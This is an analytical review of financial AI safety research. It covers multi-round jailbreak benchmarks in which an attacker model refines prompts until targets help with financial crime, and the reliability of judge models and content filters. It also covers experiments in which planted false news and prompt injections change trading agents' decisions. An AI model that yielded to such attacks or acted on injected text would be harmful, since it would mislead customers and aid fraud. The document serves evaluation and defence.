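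The figures for misrepresentation fit this reading. The benchmark defines it as a false or misleading statement, or a material omission, made with intent to deceive, which puts it closer to financial misinformation than almost any other category. It had the highest compliance rate of any crime for Llama-3 under English rewriting, at 54%, and the joint highest for GPT-5.1, at 48%. For Qwen2.5, InternLM3 and GLM-4, which complied with most requests, it had the lowest rate of any crime. Llama-3 in Chinese was also an exception, doing worse on crimes than on ethics and showing no special weakness for misrepresentation. But choosing a model by its overall refusal rate is risky, because a model that is good at refusing to help launder money may still help mislead a customer.

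### Attacks over several rounds

Dimino and colleagues' benchmark, FinRedTeamBench, has 989 prompts in seven risk areas, including market abuse, fraud and digital assets. They used a language model to expand an initial set of prompts written by financial experts, then tested nine open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Three judge models labelled each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative (lawful, general guidance in place of what the user asked for) or a harmful disclosure. An answer counted as harmful if at least two judges labelled it a harmful disclosure.

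The main results use a temperature of 0, where temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. On the first attempt, the success rate ranged from 53.3% for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B to 91.7% for Olmo-3-32B-Think.

In these first attempts, the system prompt presented the model as an insider with long experience of financial crime and told it to explain schemes frankly, without moral judgement. The rates therefore describe models whose operator has already invited the harmful answer. Tarnbay would never give its assistant such instructions.

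The results for Qwen2.5-32B, which was tested in both benchmarks, show the effect of test design. It gave harmful answers to 0.13% of the plain English crime requests in FinSafetyBench and to 87.4% of the first attempts in FinRedTeamBench. The system prompt probably accounts for much of the difference, but the benchmarks also differed in how they selected requests and scored answers. FinSafetyBench contained only requests that this model had already refused, and it counted only answers with the top score as harmful. In FinRedTeamBench, Dimino and colleagues also counted low-severity answers, which their instructions to the judges define as general information that could be misused but lacks specific steps. Their judges read any intermediate reasoning the model wrote as well as its final answer, so a model could fail because of text that a bank's customer might never see.

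When the first attempt failed, a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, took over as the attacker. It received the target's answer and the judges' reasons for their verdict, then wrote a new prompt. The exchange stopped at the first harmful answer or after five rounds. By round five, success rates ranged from 80.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 99.5% for Qwen3-32B. The rate for Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which had looked the most resistant, rose from 53.3% to 95.9%.

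The rise doesn't show why persistence works. Dimino and colleagues attribute the rise to adaptation, in which the attacker learns from each failure. But more attempts would raise the rate even if the attacker learned nothing. As a rough guide, if each of five attempts on Nemotron-3-Nano had an independent 53.3% chance of success, the total would reach

$$1 - (1 - 0.533)^5 \approx 97.8\%$$

which is slightly more than the 95.9% in the experiment. Real attempts aren't independent, because some prompts are harder than others, so the formula overstates what blind repetition would achieve. The only way to separate the two explanations is a control in which the attacker rephrases the prompt just as often but gets no feedback. The paper reports no such control.

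If attackers learn from the feedback in refusals, making refusals less informative should make attacks harder. If they succeed mostly because they can try many times, operators would do better to limit how often one account can try.

Temperature had little effect. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the success rate by between −2.5 and +3.4 points, and the rate fell for Qwen3-8B. The paper used 989 prompts and reports no margins of error, so several of these changes could be due to chance. They only weakly support the idea that refusals depend on a model's first few words.

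### The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score

An attack success rate treats a vague hint and a detailed plan as the same failure. Dimino and colleagues propose a second measure, the Risk-Adjusted Harm Score, that takes severity into account. For a single answer, it is

$$s = \alpha\, p_{SA} \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, p_{HD}\, \bar{w}\,(1 - \gamma \bar{d}) \;-\; \lambda \tilde{H}$$

and a model's score is the average of *s* over all prompts. Higher is better.

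The first term is a reward, where *p*<sub>SA</sub> is the share of the three judges who called the answer a safe alternative. The parameter α, set at 0.5, balances this reward against the penalty for harm.

The second term is that penalty, which grows with *p*<sub>HD</sub>, the share of judges who found a harmful disclosure, and with *w̄*, the average severity they gave it. Low severity counts as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. The factor in brackets reduces the penalty if the answer carries a legal or ethical disclaimer. In this factor, *d̄* is the share of judges who noticed a disclaimer and γ is 0.2, so the penalty falls by a fifth if all three judges notice one.

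The last term penalises disagreement between the judges. *H̃* is the entropy of the three verdicts, scaled to be 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when each picks a different label. The weight on *H̃*, λ, is 0.1.

Suppose two judges find a harmful disclosure, one of high and one of medium severity, while the third calls the answer a safe alternative. One of the three notes a disclaimer. The average severity is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.833, and the disclaimer factor is 1 − 0.2 × 1/3, or 0.933. The reward and the penalty for harm give

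$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \;-\; 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.833 \times 0.933 \;=\; 0.167 - 0.259 \;=\; -0.093$$

Two verdicts against one have an entropy of

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{1}{3}}{\ln 3} = 0.579$$

which takes off another 0.058. The answer scores about −0.15.

Small changes to the verdicts show what the formula rewards:

| Verdicts | Score |
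|---|---|
| Three safe alternatives | +0.50 |
| Three refusals | 0 |
| The worked case | −0.15 |
| The worked case, without the disclaimer | −0.17 |
| The worked case, but the third judge calls the answer a refusal | −0.32 |
| Three harmful disclosures, all of high severity, no disclaimer | −0.50 |

The disclaimer barely affects the score, but the third judge's choice between "safe alternative" and "refusal" changes it from −0.15 to −0.32, even though the judge has found no harm in the answer in either case. The two labels can be hard to tell apart in practice, so some of the differences between models may come from how politely they decline.

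Averaging also hides differences in risk. A model that always refuses scores 0, and so does one that gives perfect safe alternatives to half the prompts and detailed criminal plans to the other half. A bank wouldn't regard these as equally risky, so the score is useful only alongside the attack success rate. The authors also chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from data on losses.

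The score separates some models that have the same success rate. By round five, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had both failed on 98.9% of prompts, but their scores were −0.341 and −0.304, which suggests that Nemotron's failures were milder or that the judges agreed less about them.

Dimino and colleagues also conclude from the score that longer attacks draw out more severe content. Their table supports this much less clearly than it supports the rise in frequency. For Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, the success rate rose by 80% between the first attempt and round five, while the score fell only from −0.211 to −0.266. If the later successes had been as harmful as the early ones, and the remaining answers had counted for little, the score should have fallen to about −0.38. In all nine models, the score fell by a smaller proportion than the success rate rose. The later disclosures may have been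 no worse than the earlier ones, or even milder. The paper would have to report the severity of each round's new successes separately to settle this.

### Help with wrongdoing and false text

Only 90 of the 989 prompts in FinRedTeamBench (9%) concern false information: 31 on market rumours, 28 on financial misinformation and 31 on disinformation campaigns. Other categories, such as investment fraud and accounting manipulation, also involve deceiving people, but the judges rated how much practical help an answer gave. The paper doesn't report success rates by category, and a model that refused all 90 prompts could still have an attack success rate of 91%.

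The judges' severity scale is also a poor fit for misinformation, because high severity means detailed instructions that directly enable illegal or harmful activity. A short post that falsely calls Quillmere's returns guaranteed could cost its readers money, but it contains no instructions, so a judge might rate it low or not flag it at all. FinSafetyBench has the same bias, because its designers told DeepSeek-V3 to write requests that explicitly ask for the steps of the misconduct.

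At least one developer of financial models included disinformation in its own tests. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) describe five models that they fine-tuned mostly on financial text in English, French and German. They used 860 samples to test the models' safety in nine categories, including disinformation and prompt injection. They planned to have a judge model compare each answer with a description of the safe behaviour, and to measure toxicity with Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. The published results contain only the average toxicity scores.

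Toxicity is the wrong measure for financial misinformation, because a false claim such as "Quillmere charges 0.58% a year" can be polite. The scores are still useful for comparing the effects of fine-tuning, since Caillaut and colleagues trained all five models on the same data. Compared with the original models, average toxicity nearly tripled in Llama Pro Finance 70B and nearly quadrupled in Qwen Open Finance R 8B, but it fell by about half in the Gemma model and by two thirds in the larger Qwen model. The developers hadn't expected this. As in Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the effect depended on the model.

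The closest comparison that measures the false text itself comes from health. Hussain, Zhao and Vincent (2025), in *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs*, ran 109 attacks three times each on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave 981 answers. The attacks concerned three claims that fact-checkers had debunked, for example that colloidal silver is a safe treatment for babies. An answer counted as a success only if it contained explicit misinformation, such as a post endorsing the claim or an invented study supporting it. Success rates were 89.0% for Llama, 85.9% for GPT-3.5 and 80.7% for Gemini.

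These rates overestimate how often ordinary attackers would succeed, because Hussain and colleagues kept only attacks that worked during development. GPT-3.5 was both attacker and target in their initial trial, yet previously successful attacks still failed on it about one time in seven. The same attack can therefore give different results on different runs, which makes a single run a noisy measurement.

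They then compared the successful answers with health posts from the discussion site Reddit. The models' misinformation tended to be a structured argument, while people's relied more on personal stories. Both used fake sources to sound credible. Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases separated the jailbroken text from genuine Reddit posts with 99.3% accuracy, and from Reddit misinformation with 99.0%. Accuracy was lower, at 86.5%, for telling true Reddit posts from false ones.

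The 99.3% may again reflect the writer's habits rather than falsehood, since a language model wrote all the false texts and people wrote the true ones. The 99.0% makes this likely, since both sides of that comparison were false. At Tarnbay the same model writes both the correct and the wrong answers, so a classifier that recognises a model's style couldn't tell them apart. The study also didn't measure whether readers believed the false text, so its results don't show how much harm the posts would do.

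### Reliability of the judges

All of these rates depend on judge models, and the evidence for the judges' accuracy varies. Hou and colleagues did the most thorough check of the four groups. Three people with graduate training in finance labelled 100 answers for each of the three attacks, about half of which Qwen3-32B had marked as successes. They recorded a success only if the rewritten request still asked for wrongdoing and the answer gave usable help. This rule is sensible because an attack can soften a request until it is harmless, and answering it is then no failure.

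The judge agreed with the majority of the three people in 93.6% of cases. It recognised 91.5% of the answers they considered successes and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the others. Hou and colleagues infer that their published rates may slightly understate the true ones, but the direction of the error depends on the rate. Given how they drew the sample, the figures imply that people rejected about 4% of the answers the judge counted as successes and found harm in about 9% of those it counted as failures. If those shares hold for every model, a measured rate of 35% corresponds to about 39% by human judgement, and a measured 90% to about 87%, differences too small to change the overall findings.

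The strict threshold leaves out some answers that matter in finance. Answers that score 7 to 9 contain usable or even illegal steps, together with warnings or lawful advice. They made up 1.6% to 12.5% of answers in the character-level attack, depending on the model and language. One answer, which scored 7 and so didn't count as a success, recommended a fund in a context of misleading clients and added the standard reminder that returns are not guaranteed.

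Hou and colleagues also rejudged one set of answers, from Qwen2.5-32B under the character-level attack, with three other methods. For English-language crime prompts, their main judge gave a success rate of 93%, two other judge models gave 96% and 87%, and a program that searches for refusal phrases gave 80%. They take the consistently high rates as evidence that their conclusion doesn't depend on the method. However, two methods can give similar rates while classifying different answers as harmful, and the phrase-matching program's verdicts had almost no correlation with the main judge's (−0.07 in English and 0.06 in Chinese). The main judge's correlations with the other two judge models, from 0.59 to 0.78, are better evidence that the conclusion holds across methods.

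Dimino and colleagues report no comparison between the judges' labels and human labels. A majority vote among three judges can correct one judge's mistake, but not a mistake that all three make. This is a real possibility here, because the judges are instructed to choose "harmful disclosure" if the model "directly answers or provides operational details". A judge who takes this literally would flag any direct answer, including one that a university lecturer might give. The published example prompts can't be used to estimate how often this happened, because the authors rewrote them to be harmless.

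In the health study, Hussain and colleagues chose Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge after comparing three candidates with human labels on just 20 answers. Gemini matched all 20 labels for whether an answer contained misinformation, while Llama 3.1-8B matched only half, no better than chance. Gemini was also one of the models tested, so it judged its own answers. A later manual review found that Gemini had wrongly marked 18 of the 981 answers as misinformation. All 18 repeated the false claim before rejecting it.

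The same judge was less accurate on posts by ordinary people. Of the 160 Reddit posts it flagged in two collections, 20 were false alarms, mostly personal experiences and jokes. In a separate check, the misinformation it missed included references to particular people, standards and local budget details that it may have had no information about. Financial claims often include such references.

Giving the judge a source document doesn't fully solve this. Caillaut and colleagues used a judge model to check whether their models' answers matched the financial documents behind them. One question asked for a company's operating cash flow in fiscal year 2023, but the document gave two figures, 5,641 and 9,108, without saying which year each belonged to. One model answered with the bare figure "$5,641", and the judge gave it 0.20 out of 1 for faithfulness to the document. Another wrote a full sentence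 with $9,108 and got a perfect score, although the document supported both answers equally and the answer listed in the test's key was $5,641 million.

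## Tests of content filters on financial text

A content filter does much the same job as the judge models in these benchmarks, but must decide while a customer waits. In tests at Bloomberg, general-purpose filters caught at most 35% of the unsafe messages sent to financial assistants. Filters trained on financial rules score far better in their developers' own tests, but the developers rarely report how often the filters would block ordinary customers' messages.

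### How developers build a filter

To build a filter, a developer starts with a policy, a written list of risk categories. One policy reproduced in *CourtGuard* (2026) treats investment recommendations as violations if they come without a disclaimer or an acknowledgement of risk, but allows general education. The developer then collects examples, labels each one as safe or as a breach of a category, and trains a model on them.

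In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, 989 of them financial, and had GPT-4o write harmful requests around each term. Three models from different developers then sorted the examples into 13 harm categories or "unharmful", and the researchers kept an example only if at least two models chose the same label. Authors with banking experience checked the financial test items.

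Some labels are still debatable. One published example is a question about arbitrage betting (backing every outcome with different bookmakers to lock in a profit). It is labelled harmful, although according to the accompanying explanation the practice isn't always illegal. A filter trained on such labels learns to block questions that an operator may want to answer.

A trained filter gives each text a score, often the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe", and blocks the text if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Poly-Guard* that some commercial filters reveal only the verdict. They also see no clear evidence that the probabilities from open filters are calibrated, so a score of 0.9 may not correspond to a 90% chance of harm. Operators therefore have to find a workable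 threshold by testing.

Testers use four measures. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

### Bloomberg's taxonomy and test data

Gehrmann and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for investment firms, brokers and technology vendors. It has twelve content categories, plus two (jurisdiction and product) that adjust the others. Some categories are general, such as offensive language and personal information. Others are specific to finance: "financial services impartiality" covers advice, price predictions and suggested trading partners, and "financial services misconduct" includes market manipulation, bribery and the use of non-public information.

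"Counterfactual narrative", the category closest to financial misinformation, means information based on a false premise, such as a question that assumes a named person caused a crisis. Gehrmann and colleagues also cite an answer that rewrites a company's headlines in a more shocking style.

Fund managers give financial advice as a normal part of their business, but a technology vendor whose assistant gives it by accident may become subject to rules the vendor never planned to meet.

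The test data came from four red-teaming events on question-answering systems. The participants had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and all were trained in the taxonomy. They produced 10,400 inputs, of which 5,898 were unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were unsafe. At least three trained annotators labelled most examples by majority vote, though two experts labelled 2,337 examples without detailed instructions. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no filter should flag.

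Gehrmann and colleagues tested four open filters, all from 2024 or earlier: the original Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3, AEGIS (the "permissive" version) and ShieldGemma-9B. They ran each one as supplied, then with descriptions of the missing financial categories added to its prompt. The table shows the percentage of texts flagged before and after that change. A flag counted even if the filter assigned the wrong category.

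| Inputs | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual narrative | 4 → 1 | 16 → 18 | 13 → 21 | 5 → 26 |
| Financial services misconduct | 23 → 19 | 37 → 43 | 43 → 56 | 16 → 55 |
| Financial services impartiality | 1 → 1 | 32 → 35 | 5 → 16 | 0 → 73 |
| Confidential disclosure | 1 → 2 | 14 → 15 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 24 |
| Defamation | 2 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 12 → 20 | 10 → 15 |
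| Personal information | 1 → 0 | 41 → 38 | 6 → 7 | 0 → 41 |
| Prompt injection and jailbreaking | 4 → 1 | 17 → 18 | 12 → 17 | 4 → 20 |
| Irrelevance | 6 → 0 | 11 → 9 | 13 → 16 | 7 → 7 |
| Offensive language | 20 → 0 | 15 → 15 | 43 → 52 | 30 → 50 |
| Discrimination (10 examples) | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 60 | 20 → 20 |
| Social media headline risk | 23 → 1 | 26 → 25 | 46 → 49 | 40 → 42 |
| **All unsafe inputs** | 7 → 2 | 22 → 23 | 17 → 22 | 10 → 35 |
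| **Ordinary business questions** | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 5.2 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 32.8 |

No filter detected more than 26% of the 287 counterfactual narratives. Even that figure overstates their performance, because when the filter also had to assign the right category, the best F1 score was 0.25 and the other three filters scored 0.03 or less. The filters did better on misconduct, probably because it overlaps with the ordinary crimes that general filters are trained to recognise.

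Little of ShieldGemma's apparent improvement is real. With the added categories, it flagged 35% of unsafe inputs but also 33% of ordinary business questions, so it barely distinguished between the two. It seems to have reacted more to financial subject matter than to wrongdoing, which would also explain why it flagged 73% of requests for advice.

The filters did even worse on the assistants' answers. As supplied, they caught between 1% and 12% of the unsafe ones. With the added categories, ShieldGemma caught 25%, but only 18% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Flagging answers at random would have been right 10.5% of the time, the share of all answers that were unsafe.

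### Why general categories missed financial risks

Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that a filter learns its developer's categories during training and that a few new lines in its prompt can't replace them. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the filters also did badly on risks they were trained to detect. The "social media headline risk" category covers familiar topics such as violence, weapons and drugs. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and AEGIS had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.76 on their own developers' test sets, but only 0.34, 0.55 and 0.58 on Bloomberg's headline-risk examples. Differences in definition may explain some of the drop, though Gehrmann and colleagues doubt that they explain most of it.

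The filters also missed violations that resembled ordinary office work. None flagged a question about which documents would show how to keep breaches of environmental and governance standards out of a quarterly disclosure. Even a bank's own filter may focus on general harms. The categories that *Banking Done Right* lists for Ryt AI include harmful language, privacy breaches and politically sensitive content, but none is specific to finance.

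Bloomberg sells financial information systems, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that finance needs specialised safeguards. A separate test by Kang and colleagues, who ran 19 filters on synthetic financial text, gave more mixed results. Two of the group list an affiliation with the AI-security vendor Virtue AI. They drew rules from guidance by FINRA, the U.S. Treasury and others, had weakly safeguarded models write texts that clearly broke them, and then rewrote these into safe texts on the same topics.

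Recall ranged from 0% for Microsoft's Azure Content Safety to 86% for IBM's Granite Guardian 3B. Llama Guard 2 found 83% of the breaches, but its F1 score of 0.646 implies that only about 53% of its flags were correct. If half of the examples were safe, as the design intended, the filter must have flagged nearly three quarters of the safe ones. By the same calculation, Granite Guardian flagged about 4% of the safe examples.

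Some general filters can detect financial crime when it is explicit in a request. Bloomberg's testers also sent requests for advice, off-topic questions and prompts with false premises, which the same filters may well let through.

### Filters trained on financial text

The obvious response to Bloomberg's results is to train a filter on financial rules. Choi and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, trained such a filter, ExpGuard, for finance, medicine and law. On financial requests it had an F1 score of 94.1%, against 84.8% for the best general filters and between 0% and 6% for four commercial or ready-made moderation tools. On answers it scored 96.7%, against 91.8% for the best general filter.

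The specialist examples probably explain less of ExpGuard's lead than the headline results suggest. When Choi and colleagues left them out of training, the score across all three fields fell from 93.3% to 85.3% for requests but only from 92.7% to 92.0% for answers. The training and test examples also came from the same process, which favours ExpGuard over its competitors.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Alibaba, derived 35 types of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. They also paired requests that seek a violation with harmless ones in nearly the same words, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones. These pairs directly address the problem of filters blocking investor education because they confuse discussing a violation with trying to commit one.

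On 1,020 expert-labelled pairs of questions and answers, FinGuard's F1 score was 90.2 for questions and 85.4 for answers. GPT-5.1, without special training, scored 74.3 and 64.1. FinGuard's score on questions is less impressive than it looks because 73% of the questions were unsafe, so a filter that flagged every question would score about 84, higher than GPT-5.1 and every other competitor. Its score on answers is stronger evidence, since only 31% of answers were unsafe and flagging them all would score about 47.

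Dou and colleagues also adapted FinGuard to ten unfamiliar policy documents, which raised its F1 score from 68.4 to 93.6. These scores correspond to catching 52% and then 88% of the 100 test questions, all of which were unsafe. The test therefore could not measure false alarms, and a filter that blocked every question would have scored 100. The adaptation involved further training, so an operator could not get the same improvement just by supplying a new rulebook. FinGuard covers only Chinese, and Dou and colleagues did not test it against general jailbreaks.

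### Filters that take a written policy

Some newer filters accept the operator's policy when they are used. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One, describes a family of such filters and a dataset, DynaBench, for testing them. It reports that the filters rival leading reasoning models at applying free-form policies, in a fraction of the time. *AdaGuard* (2026) shows how much accuracy depends on the choice of policies. One of its models was right 89.3% of the time on one collection and 71.8% on DynaBench. Neither collection is specific to finance.

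It's less clear whether these models use the policy they are given. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a study of regulatory compliance that uses European data-protection law as its example, gave regulatory text to five models. Llama Guard 3 judged 51.1% of the cases correctly, barely better than guessing. The other four, all general-purpose models, got over 90% right, but their verdicts depended very little on the rule they had received.

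A model like that may work well until the rule changes. If Tarnbay gave its filter a new rule stating that performance projections were now lawful for pension funds, the filter might still block them because of what it had learned about projections in general. Tarnbay could check this by running the same text under the old and new rules and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Classifiers trained against jailbreaks

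The best figures on false refusals come from outside finance. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that the AI developer Anthropic trained to resist jailbreaks of its chatbot, Claude. The filters raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a successor that refused 0.05% of real traffic. It monitors every exchange with a check that needs little computing and uses a larger classifier as a second stage. The successor's 3.5% of extra computing is measured relative to the earlier classifier system, not the chatbot, so it can't be compared directly with the 23.7%.

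*Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested a similar two-stage design on prompt injections in legal contracts. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened each document and passed anything suspicious to the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Together they found 90.0% of the attacks with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus alone. Using Haiku alone and counting only flags with at least 95% confidence saved 0.02 cents per document, but recall fell to 84.4% and Haiku still flagged 65% of a set of harmless control texts.

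A bank might not get the same rates. Most conversations with a general chatbot are far from any forbidden topic, but a broker's customers routinely ask about returns and risk, where a forbidden answer may differ from a permitted one by a single word.

### When abuse is rare

Suppose Tarnbay's assistant has 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are abusive. Its filter catches 95% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That makes 95 correct flags and 1,998 false ones:

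$$\text{precision} = \frac{95}{95 + 1998} \approx 4.5\%$$

The filter is wrong about very few harmless conversations, but there are 999 of those for every abusive one. Other assumptions change the result a great deal:

| Abusive conversations per 100,000 | Harmless ones flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
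| 1,000 | 2% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 8,000 | 2% | 7,600 | 1,840 | 81% |

The last row uses the rate in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real traffic to language models. A broker that knows its customers' identities would probably see far fewer. In a less favourable example from Gehrmann and colleagues, 0.01% of queries are malicious, so a filter with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly blocks about 100 queries for each malicious one it stops.

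At the measured rates, Llama Guard 3 as supplied would catch 22 abusive conversations among Tarnbay's 100,000 and raise about 200 false flags. With the added financial categories, it would catch 23 and raise about 5,200 false flags. But 649 ordinary questions are too few to measure such small false-positive rates well. A filter that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of almost 0.5%, which would mean about 460 false flags in Tarnbay's conversations.

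*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), another test outside finance, found that when 2% of cases were attacks, a detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, despite a ranking score of 0.879 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The share of alerts that were correct depended as much on the kind of harmless cases in the mix as on how rare the attacks were. Tarnbay should therefore measure false alerts on its own customers' questions.

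The filter can help human reviewers even though only 4.5% of the conversations it flags are abusive. A reviewer would find about one abusive case in every 22 flagged conversations, compared with one in every 1,000 chosen at random. At three minutes each, the 2,093 flagged conversations would take about 105 hours to review, which may be acceptable for a monthly review. But if the filter blocks conversations automatically, it interrupts 1,998 legitimate ones to stop 95 abusive ones.

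Reviewers may also stop taking flags seriously. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a network-security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, while 49% correctly matched a rule but were triggered by activity that had a business reason. Staff can write exceptions to silence such alerts, and these exceptions tend to accumulate and persist. For example, an exception for Tarnbay's marketing team would also cover a dishonest marketer.

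Checking fewer cases is a more promising remedy. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends concentrating on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and a false alarm is easier to justify. Tarnbay could send human reviewers only flagged texts that a user is about to publish, or accounts with several flags. Limits on what the assistant may do, and other defences outside the filter, would further reduce the reviewers' workload.

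### True and false price claims

No threshold lets a filter separate true statements from false ones if it lacks the relevant fact. Suppose the assistant writes "Quillmere closed at 104.2 on Friday". The sentence is true in some weeks and false in others, but a filter that receives only those words must give it the same score every time.

In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, models judged single news paragraphs with accuracy close to chance, and their errors show that they relied on cues other than the facts. They tended to reject forecasts they couldn't verify, such as a report projecting a fall of nearly 30% in Tesla's earnings, and to accept invented figures about McDonald's in a story that read like a Reuters report.

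Telling a model to be more suspicious may only replace missed errors with false alarms. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested whether fourteen models could find errors in financial statements using a checklist. Nine of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported errors in at least 95% of the 43 error-free statements.

If the operator supplies Friday's official price, a short program can compare the two numbers, but the check is only as reliable as the source of that price.

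## Experiments with false information in the assistant's sources

A usually reliable source can carry a false report. On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and posted that there had been two explosions in the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, according to *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). Investors sold because they believed the report, even though it didn't tell them to sell.

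False information in an assistant's sources can lead it to mislead an honest customer, even if it still refuses every request it should. If Tarnbay's assistant retrieves a forged notice that Quillmere has dropped its exit charge, it may tell the customer that she can sell next year without a charge. Unlike a prompt injection, the notice contains no instructions that a filter could detect.

### False facts and instructions in a trading test

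In October 2026, Wang and Saxena at Texas A&M University compared false reports with prompt injection. They tested trading agents, which take actions themselves instead of only writing answers. The American broker Robinhood already lets customers connect such agents to their accounts.

The main agent made one call to GPT-4o-mini for each decision. It received standing instructions to follow price trends, along with real prices and technical indicators for one of 15 American stocks, its own holdings and some news. The experimenters recorded whether it chose to buy, sell or hold, then added one false item to the news and ran the agent again. An attack succeeded if the action or the number of shares changed. The decision never changed in 150 repeat runs without a false item, so random variation in the model's answers can't explain the results.

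| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Invented agreement between several sources | 61.6% |
| Selected indicators, with a request to use only those | 52.5% |
| Vague claim that opinion had turned | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| **All instructions (prompt injection)** | **13.8%** |

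The categories of false information and instructions overlap slightly, because the selected indicators came with an instruction. Without those indicators, the average for false information would be about 64%. One of the four kinds of instruction was designed to misuse the agent's tools, but the agent had none. Excluding that kind raises the rate for instructions to 16.2%, which is still far below the rate for false information.

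Wang and Saxena's explanation is that an instruction to ignore the trading policy conflicts with the agent's task, while acting on news is the task. This seems right for an agent that can only buy, sell or hold. Prompt injection is still a concern for Tarnbay, because a customer assistant has a much looser task. Wang and Saxena cite earlier work in which direct prompt injection succeeded at least 90% of the time on general-purpose models.

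Two false reports, one of a chief executive's arrest and one of a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. With only 15 stocks, the true rate could be as low as 78%. Reports that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. The agent therefore responded to which company a claim was about, but it could not check whether the claim was true.

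The attack also seems to have relied on how credible the report sounded. When the experimenters removed the attribution or the urgency from the arrest report but kept the claim the same, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. They tested only one claim about one stock, repeated five times, so the result can't show that form matters more than content in general. But it suggests why a filter would struggle. Genuine breaking news also has attribution and urgency, so a filter that removed them would stop the agent from reacting to real events too.

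In a test on three stocks, the strongest attack still succeeded every time after the experimenters added 240 other headlines alongside the false report. These were general market headlines, and none contradicted the false report. Wang and Saxena leave for future work a harder test in which genuine reporting on the same company contradicts the claim.

Some of the low rates in the study are misleading, because an agent can accept a false report without changing its decision. The invented indicators, which favoured the stock, changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to hold. They changed only 12% when it had planned to buy, since more good news gave it little reason to change its decision. Similarly, no attack changed the decision of an agent that already owned the stock, because it was about to sell anyway. In all these cases, an assistant that explained its reasons to a customer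 might still have repeated the falsehood.

### Larger models and teams of models

An obvious defence is to use a better model. Wang and Saxena ran five of the strongest attacks on two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks and three repetitions:

| Model | False event | Vague opinion | Invented indicators | Invented agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
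| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

The average counts false events twice, because two of the five attacks were of that kind.

GPT-4o probably rejected the invented indicators because they contradicted the real ones it had received, whereas it had nothing to check a report of an arrest against. GPT-5, a reasoning model, did much better than GPT-4o on false events (43%, down from 93%) but much worse on invented indicators. These differences largely cancel out in the averages, which are similar, and from which Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5 is no safer than GPT-4o. GPT-5's answers may also vary more from run to run, because the experimenters couldn't set its temperature. They had checked for random variation only with GPT-4o-mini, so some of the 45% may be due to random variation rather than false news.

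In all these tests the false item carried a marker identifying it as adversarial, which no real forger would add. The experimenters therefore repeated the attack, placing the item first in the feed as an ordinary headline. They used three stocks and 12 items that had worked well against GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | With marker | As an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
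| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A bank that ran only the first test would have concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The marker and the item's position changed together, so the test doesn't show which of them mattered.

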